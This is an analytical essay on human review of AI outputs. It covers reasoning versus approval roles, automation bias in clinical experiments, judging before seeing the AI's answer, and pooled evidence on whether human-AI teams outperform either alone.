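**Does the decision change when the evidence changes but the output stays the same?** This test applies Nozick's idea to the reviewer. Suppose the lecturer receives the essay that challenges its question, with the draft mark of 52, and another essay that really has missed the point, with the same mark and comment. If she approves both, her decisions follow the draft and not the essays, and she is like the software that looked for snow. Her record might still look excellent, because someone who approves everything will be right as often as the system is, even if that is 95 times in 100.

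**Could the person still decide and give reasons without the system's output?** In this case, the lecturer has only the essay and the marking criteria. This test borrows from Baum and Laux's distinction but is stricter, because she must be able to reach a mark in practice and explain it to the student. She doesn't have to work as fast as the system or agree with it. The test removes only the system's answer to the question being decided, so the surgeon can keep her display when deciding whether to cut.

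Someone in a reasoning role should pass both tests, because a person can pass one and fail the other. An experienced marker could mark every essay unaided but, when tired, might approve the same mark of 52 for two very different essays. An administrator with no training in history might reject a draft because its comment mentions a graph that isn't in the essay. Her decision depends on the evidence, but she couldn't have marked the essay herself.

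Neither test is a validated measure. The change in the evidence has to be one that should affect the decision, and the reviewer also needs to receive some unchanged cases, because otherwise a reviewer who alters marks at random would seem to respond to the change. The intensive-care doctor might pass both tests and still miss the same things the system misses.

### A prompt writer, an editor, a second marker and a citation checker

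Job titles don't reliably predict who passes the two tests. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) quotes a teacher who asked an image generator for a picture for a school presentation about handwashing. She noticed the picture had no soap dispensers, so she changed her prompt and tried again. She passes both tests because she would have judged the same picture differently for another lesson and, even without a picture from the AI, could have said what the children needed to see.

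A colleague who writes a single marking prompt for 300 essays frames the question for all of them, and he has to reason about what the department should reward. But he would write the same prompt whatever a particular student had written, so he has a reasoning role in setting the marking policy but not in deciding any student's mark.

Editors differ in the same way. A researcher in the survey used ChatGPT to revise his paper's abstract and toned down phrases such as "groundbreaking" because they did not suit scientific writing. He knew the research and could have written the abstract himself. Someone who polishes the tone of 300 feedback comments without seeing the essays would make the same edits whatever the essays contained.

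*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) warns that users often accept AI text with few changes instead of working out their own arguments. But counting the changes wouldn't show who had reasoned. Lee and colleagues point out that a person who leaves a draft unchanged may have considered it carefully and decided it needed no editing.

A second marker who receives only the essay and the criteria has a reasoning role, because he has no draft mark to approve. If he receives the essay with the system's mark of 52 and the lecturer's approval of it, and has to say whether he agrees, he has an approval role, even though he is still called a second marker. He may read the essay closely and object, but a university that relies on this should check whether he does.

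The citation checker in a law firm is harder to classify. He compares each case cited in an AI-written brief with the sentence it is meant to support. He would object if a case didn't support its sentence, and he can judge that without relying on the AI, so he has a reasoning role in deciding whether the citations hold up. He doesn't have one for the brief as a whole, because he can't tell from checking citations whether the AI left out a stronger case or whether the firm should make the argument. The firm would therefore be wrong to tell a client that he had reviewed the brief.

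### What workers say about their own thinking

Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people, recruited through the online platform Prolific, who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants gave 936 usable examples of this use, including drafting documents, looking up information and asking for advice. For each example, they said whether they had thought critically and explained their answer. They also rated their confidence in the AI, in their own ability to do the task, and in their ability to evaluate the output.

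They reported critical thinking in 555 of the examples, or 59%. Lee and colleagues used a statistical model to relate these answers to features of the task and the person. Each additional point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with roughly half the odds of reporting critical thinking. Each additional point of confidence in doing the task oneself was associated with about 30% higher odds, and in evaluating the output, about 36% higher odds. General trust in generative AI showed no clear association once the model included the other factors.

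Most participants also said that thinking took less effort with AI. They reported less effort for putting ideas together in 76% of the examples where they considered it relevant, but for evaluating and checking quality in only 55%. In written answers, they described moving from gathering information to verifying it, from solving problems to fitting the AI's answer into their work, and from doing tasks to what Lee and colleagues call "stewardship", guiding and assessing the AI while remaining accountable for the result.

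When participants described their critical thinking, 114 mentioned comparing the output with outside sources, and 125 mentioned checking it against clear criteria, such as whether code ran. Only 30 mentioned writing or revising the prompt, and six mentioned working out their goal. This fits an approval role, where the person comes in after the system has produced an answer. But before answering, participants had seen examples of critical thinking that included checking an email's tone and verifying code, which may have brought checking to mind more readily than framing a question.

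The survey also can't show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. People may have more confidence in AI on easy tasks, which need less thought. Lee and colleagues found that some participants confused less effort in using the tool with less effort in thinking critically. People's confidence in their own ability may also be misplaced. About 72% of the sample was under 35, and all participants were fluent English speakers.

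Better questions might not remove the difficulty, because a worker can sincerely report that she thought critically about a draft and still have approved it without noticing that the evidence contradicted it. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) reports that researchers have still not clearly defined critical thinking in AI use and have mostly relied on measures designed before these tools existed. Lee and colleagues suggest asking people to think aloud as they work, or giving them tasks to perform.

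### Whether checking is reasoning

Many participants counted checking as critical thinking, and there is a good case that they were right. Bloom's taxonomy, the classification of thinking skills that Lee and colleagues used, includes judging information against criteria. A mathematician checking someone else's proof follows every step and may find a mistake the writer missed. One nurse in the survey checked an AI-written leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines, which meant consulting evidence outside the leaflet.

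Choosing what to check can also take judgement. In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) treat oversight as an ability people can develop, which includes recognising when something calls for reflection. The paper is conceptual, so it offers no evidence on how well people can learn this.

The first objection to treating checking as a reasoning role is that a checker starts from someone else's answer. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) acknowledges that AI can redistribute mental effort as well as reduce it, but raises the concern that people will hand over ideas and judgement before forming a position of their own. Checking is especially poor at catching omissions. Every statement in a note about gastritis could be accurate and well sourced while the patient has mesenteric ischaemia, which the note never mentions.

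Many checkers also lack the time or knowledge to do more than look for obvious faults. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 58 participants described obstacles to inspecting the AI's answers, such as not knowing the subject well enough, and 44 mentioned a lack of time. One sales representative said he used AI to meet a daily quota and had little time to think about the results. Another participant left verification to colleagues because it wasn't part of her job.

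Checking does involve reasoning, but these objections show that a checker may be answering a narrower question than the one the organisation has to decide. The nurse reasoned about whether the leaflet agreed with the guidelines, which is a different question from whether a particular patient needed a leaflet or a conversation. If a hospital also wants her judgement on the second question, her role has to include considering the patient before she reads the leaflet.

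## Whether people catch AI errors, and whether judging first helps

Judging first means recording a judgement before seeing the system's answer, as when a hospital asks the nurse to consider the patient before she reads the leaflet. It is meant to reduce anchoring and help people catch more of the system's mistakes. Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, where a case usually has an established answer and researchers can score a diagnosis more easily than an essay mark.

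Two rates describe how well someone reviews AI outputs. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Suppose 30 of the 300 draft marks are wrong. The lecturer corrects 18 of them, a catch rate of 60%, but also changes 27 of the 270 correct marks, a false override rate of 10%. Her review raises the number of wrong marks from 30 to 39 (12 that she missed and 27 that she introduced).

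If the system is right in a share *p* of cases, and the reviewer has a catch rate of *c* and a false override rate of *f*, the share of right answers after her review is

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

The lecturer's review improves on the system only if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *pf*. If the system is right nine times in ten, her catch rate must be more than nine times her false override rate, but it is only six times. Improving on the system gets harder as systems become more accurate, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly override.

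### A heart-sound classifier that stops working

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what doctors do when a system they believe to be reliable begins to fail. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The rest were 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, looked at two visual displays of each, and classified it as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI recommendation. Participants read in the instructions that the AI had been 96% accurate when its developers validated it.

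The researchers had in fact edited the recommendations by hand. Nine recommendations were right in the first block of ten recordings, then six, five and none in the later blocks. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the display of a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone wrong.

Half the participants saw the recommendation before they listened. The other half first listened, classified the sound and rated their confidence. They then saw the recommendation, could listen again, and gave a final answer.

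In the first block, participants' final answers were right 81% of the time, although they would have scored 90% by agreeing with the AI every time. The formula above implies that they rejected about a fifth of the AI's correct recommendations if they always caught its one error, and about a tenth if they never caught it. *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports a similar mistake in a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet, where examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases.

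By the last block, accuracy had fallen to 58%. Participants who judged first gave their initial answers without help, and the accuracy of those answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks. From the second block on, final answers were better than the AI's but worse than the unassisted ones. Participants had rejected some of the bad advice, but they would have done better without the AI.

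The last block also gives a catch rate. Every recommendation in it was wrong, so participants answered correctly only when they rejected the recommendation, which they did 58% of the time. With two possible answers, random guessing would have been correct 50% of the time.

Judging first did not help in the last block, where participants who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. This is weak evidence that judging first does harm, since each group had only 24 people and individual scores varied widely. But the participants who judged first gave more accurate initial answers than final ones, so some of them must have switched from a right answer after seeing the wrong recommendation.

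This may be because their confidence fell over the first three blocks, before their trust in the AI did, even though their unassisted accuracy held steady. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves instead of the system. Bainbridge's operator had the same reason to defer to the computer.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said it had. The other 30 had not noticed that the system went from nearly always right to always wrong. People can evidently reject individual recommendations without concluding that the system is broken, in which case they will not report it.

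The experiment was artificial. Participants had no patient in front of them, no other clinical information and no competing work. Real systems rarely fail so completely within 40 cases, and a real fault might come and go. The blocks always came in the same order, so the researchers could not rule out an order effect. They also couldn't separate the effect of the failing recommendations in the last block from that of the mismatched displays. Experience made no difference to the results, but the sample included 11 experienced physicians, too few to conclude much about experts.

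Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. When the system worked well, their participants did no better with it than the AI did alone. Pooled comparisons of many experiments show the same shortfall. When the system worked badly, participants did worse with it than people did alone.

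### Wrong advice from a chatbot

Unlike the heart-sound classifier, which gave a one-word verdict, a chatbot gives fluent reasons for its diagnosis. Those reasons might make the diagnosis easier for a doctor to check or harder to resist. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues report a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

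The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. An employer could test its own reviewers by inserting errors in the same way, provided someone removes the errors before they do harm.

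Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with sound advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians who received the advice made the right first-choice diagnosis in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

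These averages understate the effect of an error, because half of the flawed group's cases contained none. If that group did as well as the other on its three clean cases, its first-choice diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the flawed ones. That isn't quite the rate at which participants caught errors, because some who got a flawed case right may never have read the bad advice. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

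The training did not fully protect the physicians from flawed advice. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it shows that flawed advice is worse than sound advice, but not whether it is worse than no advice.

Studies of mammograms differ on how often physicians catch wrong advice. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites work from 2004 in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with worse results. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms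 correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so when the suggestion was wrong, even they followed it or made some other mistake more than half the time.

### An error that no single case reveals

People can catch some AI errors in a single case, as when a doctor with a good ear hears a murmur that the classifier missed. Other errors, like a marking system's bias against second-language writers, only show up across many cases. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) studied an error of the second kind in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, which reports two experiments with 223 Prolific participants who said they worked as doctors.

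Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, since the chance of recovery was the same in both groups.

In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of the patients who took the drug recovered, compared with 20% of those who did not. The correct estimate of its effectiveness was therefore 50 for all patients, on a scale from 0 to 100. The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and rated its effectiveness for them at 70. They gave it to only 56% of the patients labelled less sensitive, leaving many without a drug that would have helped, even though they rated its effectiveness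 for this group almost correctly, at 51.

In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct estimate of its effectiveness was zero. The doctors treated 78% of the supposedly sensitive patients and 37% of the others, and estimated the drug's effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second.

The label influenced which patients the doctors treated, and this limited what they could learn. In the second experiment, the average doctor treated about 23 of the 30 supposedly sensitive patients and saw about 16 of them recover. Only six or seven were left untreated, which made it harder to notice that patients recovered just as often without the drug. Following a wrong recommendation can therefore produce experience that seems to confirm it.

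No group in either experiment worked without labels, so the belief in a useless drug can't be attributed entirely to the AI. Vinas and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate ineffective treatments when most patients get better anyway. But the gap of about 20 points between the two sets of patients can be attributed to the label, because nothing else distinguished them.

Some deference from the doctors may have been reasonable, as Vinas and colleagues accept. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, had no medical history for the patients, and are trained to respect established classifications. Vinas and colleagues argue that the doctors' final estimates should still have followed the recoveries. That seems right for the estimates, but is less clear for the early treatment decisions, when the doctors had seen few recoveries.

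The label always appeared before the decision, so these experiments did not test judging first. Judging first probably would not have helped, because without the label a doctor had no information about the individual patient. A hospital would be more likely to find this error by comparing recovery rates across many patients, including enough untreated ones.

### Where the idea of judging first comes from

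Schlicker and colleagues took their judging-first arrangement from research on "cognitive forcing", designs that make people think before they can accept an answer. They cite the experiment in Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021), where 199 participants, who were not medical experts, were asked to replace ingredients in meals to cut carbohydrates. The researchers tried three kinds of forcing. One required people to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, one made them wait for it, and one showed it only if they asked.

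The forcing designs reduced overreliance, meaning that people followed wrong suggestions less often than they did with ordinary designs that showed a suggestion and an explanation together. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the benefit was greater on average for people who enjoy effortful thinking. An organisation that adopts judging first may therefore find that its staff dislike it and that it gives less help to those who most need it.

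A large study of skin diagnosis also supports judging first. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested an AI system and various explanations with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, the physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. But both lay people and physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own, especially when a language model's explanation came first.

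The department's account gives no figures for this effect of order. It also concerns deference, which is good or bad depending on whether the AI is right. A physician who defers less to a system that is usually correct might make more mistakes overall.

### When a good system goes first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with a system that performed well. They used a long prompt to instruct GPT-4 to analyse a case and then compare its analysis with the clinician's. The comparison listed the candidate diagnoses, showed who had proposed each, and summarised the evidence for and against them. The clinician could then discuss the case with GPT-4.

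Seventy clinicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The researchers assigned 27 of them to see the AI's analysis first and 43 to give their own answer before seeing it. The mean score was 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources alone. The 75% appears to come from the initial answers of the clinicians who judged first, since it covers the same number of cases as their final answers. If so, the rise from 75% to 82% measures what those 43 gained from the AI, but the 75% is a less direct baseline for the other 27.

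The AI alone had a mean score of 87% and a median of 89.5%, which the paper's summary rounds to 90%. A few low scores pull down a mean but hardly change a median. The clinicians' figures are also means, so 87% is the fair comparison. Clinicians who saw the AI first came within two points of the AI's mean, and the difference between the AI alone and the clinicians was not statistically significant.

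The three-point difference between the two orders was also not statistically significant. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of ten points, so it could have missed a smaller advantage for either order.

The order did seem to matter on one part of the test. Everett and colleagues separately scored "clinically actionable" decisions, the final diagnosis and next steps, which most directly affect the patient. Clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9% better on these (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The two groups did equally well at listing evidence for and against each diagnosis. The researchers hypothesize that the AI's analysis is more persuasive when clinicians see it before finishing their own. If so, the persuasion that misled doctors in other experiments was useful in this one because the advice was mostly good.

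Those who judged first still gained from the AI. After they saw its analysis, their actionable scores rose in 52 cases, fell in 12, and stayed the same in the rest. The trial did not assess the harm those 12 declines might have done, which a hospital would want to know before deciding that the gains outweighed them.

The AI was also subject to anchoring. When a clinician judged first, the system received her answer along with the case, and its supposedly independent analysis then resembled hers. In a sample of 58 cases examined after the trial, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis in 48% of the cases where she went first, compared with 3% where the AI went first. A doctor who took the system's agreement as confirmation would often have been relying on a repetition of her own opinion. The obvious fix is to have the system record its analysis before it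 receives the clinician's, so that both initial judgments are independent.

The researchers treat the whole trial as exploratory, and its limitations support that. Six clinicians assigned to judge first did not always follow the instructions. Some, for example, pasted in the case without their own answers. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so the trial can't provide a catch rate for wrong AI answers. The clinicians also worked from written cases in an experiment, with no patients waiting.

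### Warnings, explanations and evidence

Another approach is to tell reviewers which outputs to distrust, without having them judge first. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 physicians who had also had AI training. All the physicians received six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice contained deliberate errors in three of them.

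One group also received a two-part nudge. The physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them realistic expectations, and each case came with a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated the rating by averaging the outputs of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without the nudge (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be large or barely noticeable. Because the physicians received both parts together, the result doesn't show which of them helped.

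The traffic light can only warn of errors that the other models detect. In the trial, the researchers added the errors themselves, and a second model may detect those more easily than mistakes that language models in general tend to make. If three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will be green and the physician will have one more reason to accept the wrong diagnosis. The trial's result is encouraging for planted errors, but a hospital would need to test the warning on errors its own system makes.

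Explaining AI recommendations has a poor record of helping reviewers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when they worked with a systematically biased AI model. Adding explanations of the model's predictions brought accuracy to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. In the skin study by Xu and colleagues, language-model explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. According to Xu, experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users treat it as part of the evidence.

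Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes dropping the recommendation. In what Miller calls evaluative AI, the person proposes hypotheses and the system supplies evidence for and against each. Suppose a doctor suspects that a patient with abdominal pain has gastritis. Conventional software would show "gastritis, 80%" and perhaps explain why. Evaluative software would list the findings that fit gastritis and those that don't, such as pain far worse than expected from the examination. If the doctor then asked about mesenteric ischaemia, it would do the same for that diagnosis.

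Miller argues that a recommendation, even with an explanation, takes control away from the person and does not match how people make decisions. Of the listed parts of a judgement, his proposal has the doctor frame the question, weigh rival answers and decide, while the system does much of the work of finding evidence. Because the system gives no verdict, the doctor cannot slip into simply approving one.

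Under Miller's proposal, a doctor who never thinks of mesenteric ischaemia won't ask about it, although a system could reduce that risk by suggesting hypotheses to consider. The choice of evidence can also mislead. A system that lists five weak findings for gastritis and leaves out a strong one against it has in effect recommended gastritis. Miller's position paper argues for the design but doesn't show that it works. The comparison in Everett and colleagues' trial also gave evidence for and against each diagnosis, but their system offered its own diagnoses as well, so the trial did not test Miller's proposal.

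### Why the results differ

The trials' results seem to conflict on whether doctors can work safely with AI advice and whether they should see it before making their own judgment. Participants also worked on very different problems from trial to trial.

| Study | How often the AI was wrong | What could have revealed an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | One case in ten, rising to all ten | Listening to the recording | Accuracy fell from 81% to 58%; judging first did not help |
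| Qazi and colleagues, 2025 | Planted errors in three cases of six | Medical knowledge and the case notes | 14 points lower than with sound advice |
| Vinas and colleagues | Labels never informative | Recovery rates over many patients | Drug rated about 20 points more effective where the label favoured it |
| Everett and colleagues | No planted errors; mean score 87% | Comparing two analyses of the case | 85% with the AI first, 82% with it second |
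| Qazi and colleagues, 2026 | Planted errors in three cases of six | As in 2025, with a warning light for one group | 7.6 points higher with the warning |

The accuracy of the AI probably explains most of the contrast between the heart sounds and Everett and colleagues' trial. When a system is usually right, moving towards its answer will usually improve a person's own. In the last block of heart sounds, moving towards the AI's answer always meant moving towards a mistake. Experiments with accurate systems therefore tend to favour showing the AI's answer early, while experiments with failing systems tend to show the dangers of relying on it. Neither kind of experiment predicts what will happen when a system fails after a year of good performance.

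How easily a person can spot an error also matters. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports earlier evidence that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute, but a doctor who doubts a mammogram rating can only compare it with her own reading. If she is no surer of her reading than of the system's, she has little basis for choosing between them. Having her judge the mammogram before seeing the rating can ensure that she forms her own view, but it can't make that view reliable.

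The tasks also differed. Diagnosing a written case is open-ended, and a doctor who had forgotten a possible disease may recognise it as soon as the AI names it, and can then check it against the case. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, participants judged whether a heart sound was normal or abnormal, and the AI gave no reasons. A participant who heard a murmur and then read "normal" learned only that a system with a reported accuracy of 96% disagreed. This may be why reconsidering an answer after seeing the AI's helped more in the trial with written cases than in the one with heart sounds, though no experiment has compared the two tasks directly.

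Finally, the researchers measured different things. Buçinca and colleagues mainly found that people followed wrong suggestions less often, which means a higher catch rate. Schlicker and colleagues measured the share of correct answers across good and bad recommendations combined. A design could raise the catch rate without changing this overall accuracy if people also rejected more of the good advice. Everett and colleagues scored a whole written analysis, in which a doctor can earn points for sensible evidence and next steps even if her diagnosis is wrong. A department that read only each study's main finding could therefore find support for either order.

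Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who knew they were in an experiment. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of diagnostic help from language models have used written cases or structured tasks, where someone has already chosen the relevant facts. For example, a doctor who reads that the pain is "out of proportion to the examination" does not have to notice the mismatch. Few studies have tested how well people catch errors at the end of a shift, in cases where they gathered the facts themselves.

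### Accuracy and independence

Judging first can be worth doing even when it doesn't improve accuracy, because it also serves to keep the person's judgement independent of the system's answer. A lecturer who copies a correct mark of 62 from the system has not judged the essay independently. One who reads the essay closely and marks it before seeing the system's mark has done so, even if the mark is ten too low.

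The nudge from Qazi and colleagues shows that physicians can become more accurate without judging more independently. Their physicians improved partly, it seems, because warnings from other AI models showed them where to be careful. If the warnings changed and the cases did not, their decisions might well change too. That could be acceptable to a hospital that wants fewer wrong diagnoses, but it would not satisfy one that has promised patients a doctor's own opinion.

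Independent judgment is useful even to an organisation that cares only about getting the answer right. If the lecturer and the system each arrive at 62 without seeing the other's mark, their agreement is some evidence that 62 is fair, provided they don't share blind spots. If she saw the system's 62 first, her agreement adds much less. If she records a 54 before seeing the 62, the department can see that the essay needs another look. But if seeing the 62 first moves her from 54 to 60, the remaining difference is too small for anyone to notice.

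Practice is another reason to judge first. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that requiring an independent assessment may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, although it takes longer. Their experiment was too short to test the effect on skills. In a study by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who followed the instructions took 723 seconds a case when they judged first and 631 when the AI went first. The extra minute and a half is little for a difficult diagnosis, but for 300 essays it would add up to seven and a half hours, and reading each essay properly would take far longer.

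The heart-sound trial shows that judging first protects a person's initial judgement but not their final answer. The participants' initial judgements were better than the AI's in the later blocks. But the procedure let participants change their answers, and some replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A person who knows that the AI's answer is coming might also make a hasty first guess, and then even the initial judgement would be worth little.

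An organisation that wants to benefit from the initial judgement therefore has to decide what happens when it differs from the system's. The trial let the same person settle the difference while looking at a confident recommendation, and that arrangement failed. The department could instead keep both marks and send the essay to a colleague who has seen neither. The colleague may also be wrong, but the system's 62 will not have influenced him.

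## How to decide which tasks keep a person

Sending every disputed essay to a colleague who has seen neither mark takes time, so a department has to decide which tasks are worth a person's attention. It might keep a person on a task to correct the system's errors, supply facts it lacks, settle a question of contested values, answer to the student, or keep up a skill by doing the work. Each reason calls for a different role, and evidence against one does not refute the others. If lecturers turn out to be poor at spotting wrong marks, for example, the university may still owe a failing student an explanation from a lecturer.

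### Correcting errors

A task should keep a person to correct errors if the system gets some cases wrong and a reviewer would prevent enough harm to justify her time. The second condition depends on how often the system is wrong, so it can't be taken for granted.

Let *p* now be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* her false override rate. On average, each review removes *p·d* wrong decisions and adds (1 − *p*)·*f* new ones. If a wrong decision causes a loss of *L* and a review costs *c*, review pays only if

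[*p·d* − (1 − *p*)·*f*]·*L* > *c*

Suppose a lecturer catches half of the wrong marks but also changes 2% of the right ones. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| System's error rate | Wrong marks she corrects, per 100 essays | Right marks she spoils, per 100 essays | Net effect, before the cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 1.6 | 8.4 fewer wrong marks |
| 5% | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 fewer wrong marks |
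| 1% | 0.5 | 2.0 | About 1.5 more wrong marks |

She reviews equally well in all three rows, but her review stops helping once the system's error rate falls below about 4%.

Suppose each wrong mark costs the department £200 in appeals and corrections, and each review takes £5 of her time. At an error rate of 20%, a review saves an average of £16.80 in appeals and corrections, well above the £5 it costs. At 5% it saves only £1.20, so the department loses money even though the marks improve. The department might still want the review, because a student can lose his degree over a wrong mark, and £200 would badly understate that loss. At 1%, reviews increase the number of wrong marks, so no value of *L*, the loss from a wrong mark, could justify them.

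The condition assumes that a correct override gives the right answer. This is true when there are only two possible answers, such as a normal or abnormal heart sound. But a lecturer might rightly reject a mark of 68 and replace it with 50 when 58 would have been fair. If only four in five of her correct overrides produce a fair mark, the net gain at a 5% error rate falls from 0.6 to 0.1 per 100 essays.

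The condition also weights every mistake equally, but a hospital would consider a missed cancer far worse than an unnecessary scan. It treats the catch rate as fixed too, though a reviewer who sees one wrong mark in a hundred may well stop looking for them, as the vigilance studies Bainbridge cited would suggest.

A department can do better by choosing which essays to review. Suppose 15 of the 300 draft marks are wrong, and eight of those are among 40 essays that are hard for the system to mark, such as those with unusual arguments. If the lecturer reviews only these 40, and corrects wrong marks and spoils right ones at the same rates as before, the number of wrong marks falls by 3.4 on average. If she reviews all 300, it falls by only 1.8, because she spoils more marks than she corrects among the other 260. This works only if the department can tell beforehand which essays are hard for the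 system.

### What pooled experiments found

People who work with an AI system often do no better than the system does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. To put different kinds of score on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

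People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). An organisation that cared only about measured performance would, on average, have done better using the stronger of the two alone.

The loss came from decision tasks, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, where they produced open-ended work such as a text or an image, the combination did somewhat better than either alone (*g* = 0.19). Only 34 results came from creation tasks, too few to rule out no gain, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. In grading, choosing a grade band is a decision task and writing the feedback is a creation task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks often involve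 both an idea, which a person can supply, and routine filling-in, which an AI system can do.

The results also depended on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments found both patterns using the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. At identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it.

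This is awkward for organisations that install a system because it outperforms their staff and then ask the staff to check it. But in more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the evidence mostly concerns that arrangement. Only three experiments divided the sub-tasks between people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but three experiments are too few to be conclusive. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of all 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues used, attributes the pessimistic result to experimental designs that took too little account of human learning. If so, a lecturer who has used a marking system for a year and seen where it goes wrong might do better than someone using it for the first time in an experiment.

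Newer AI models have not removed the shortfall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but the researchers treat this finding as exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each step.

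The clinical evidence is similar. Liu and colleagues analysed 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* (Hindustan Times) reports that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) quotes the analysis as concluding that the teams did not outperform medical AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* adds that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. That comparison is too broad to settle whether clinicians should make their own assessment first.

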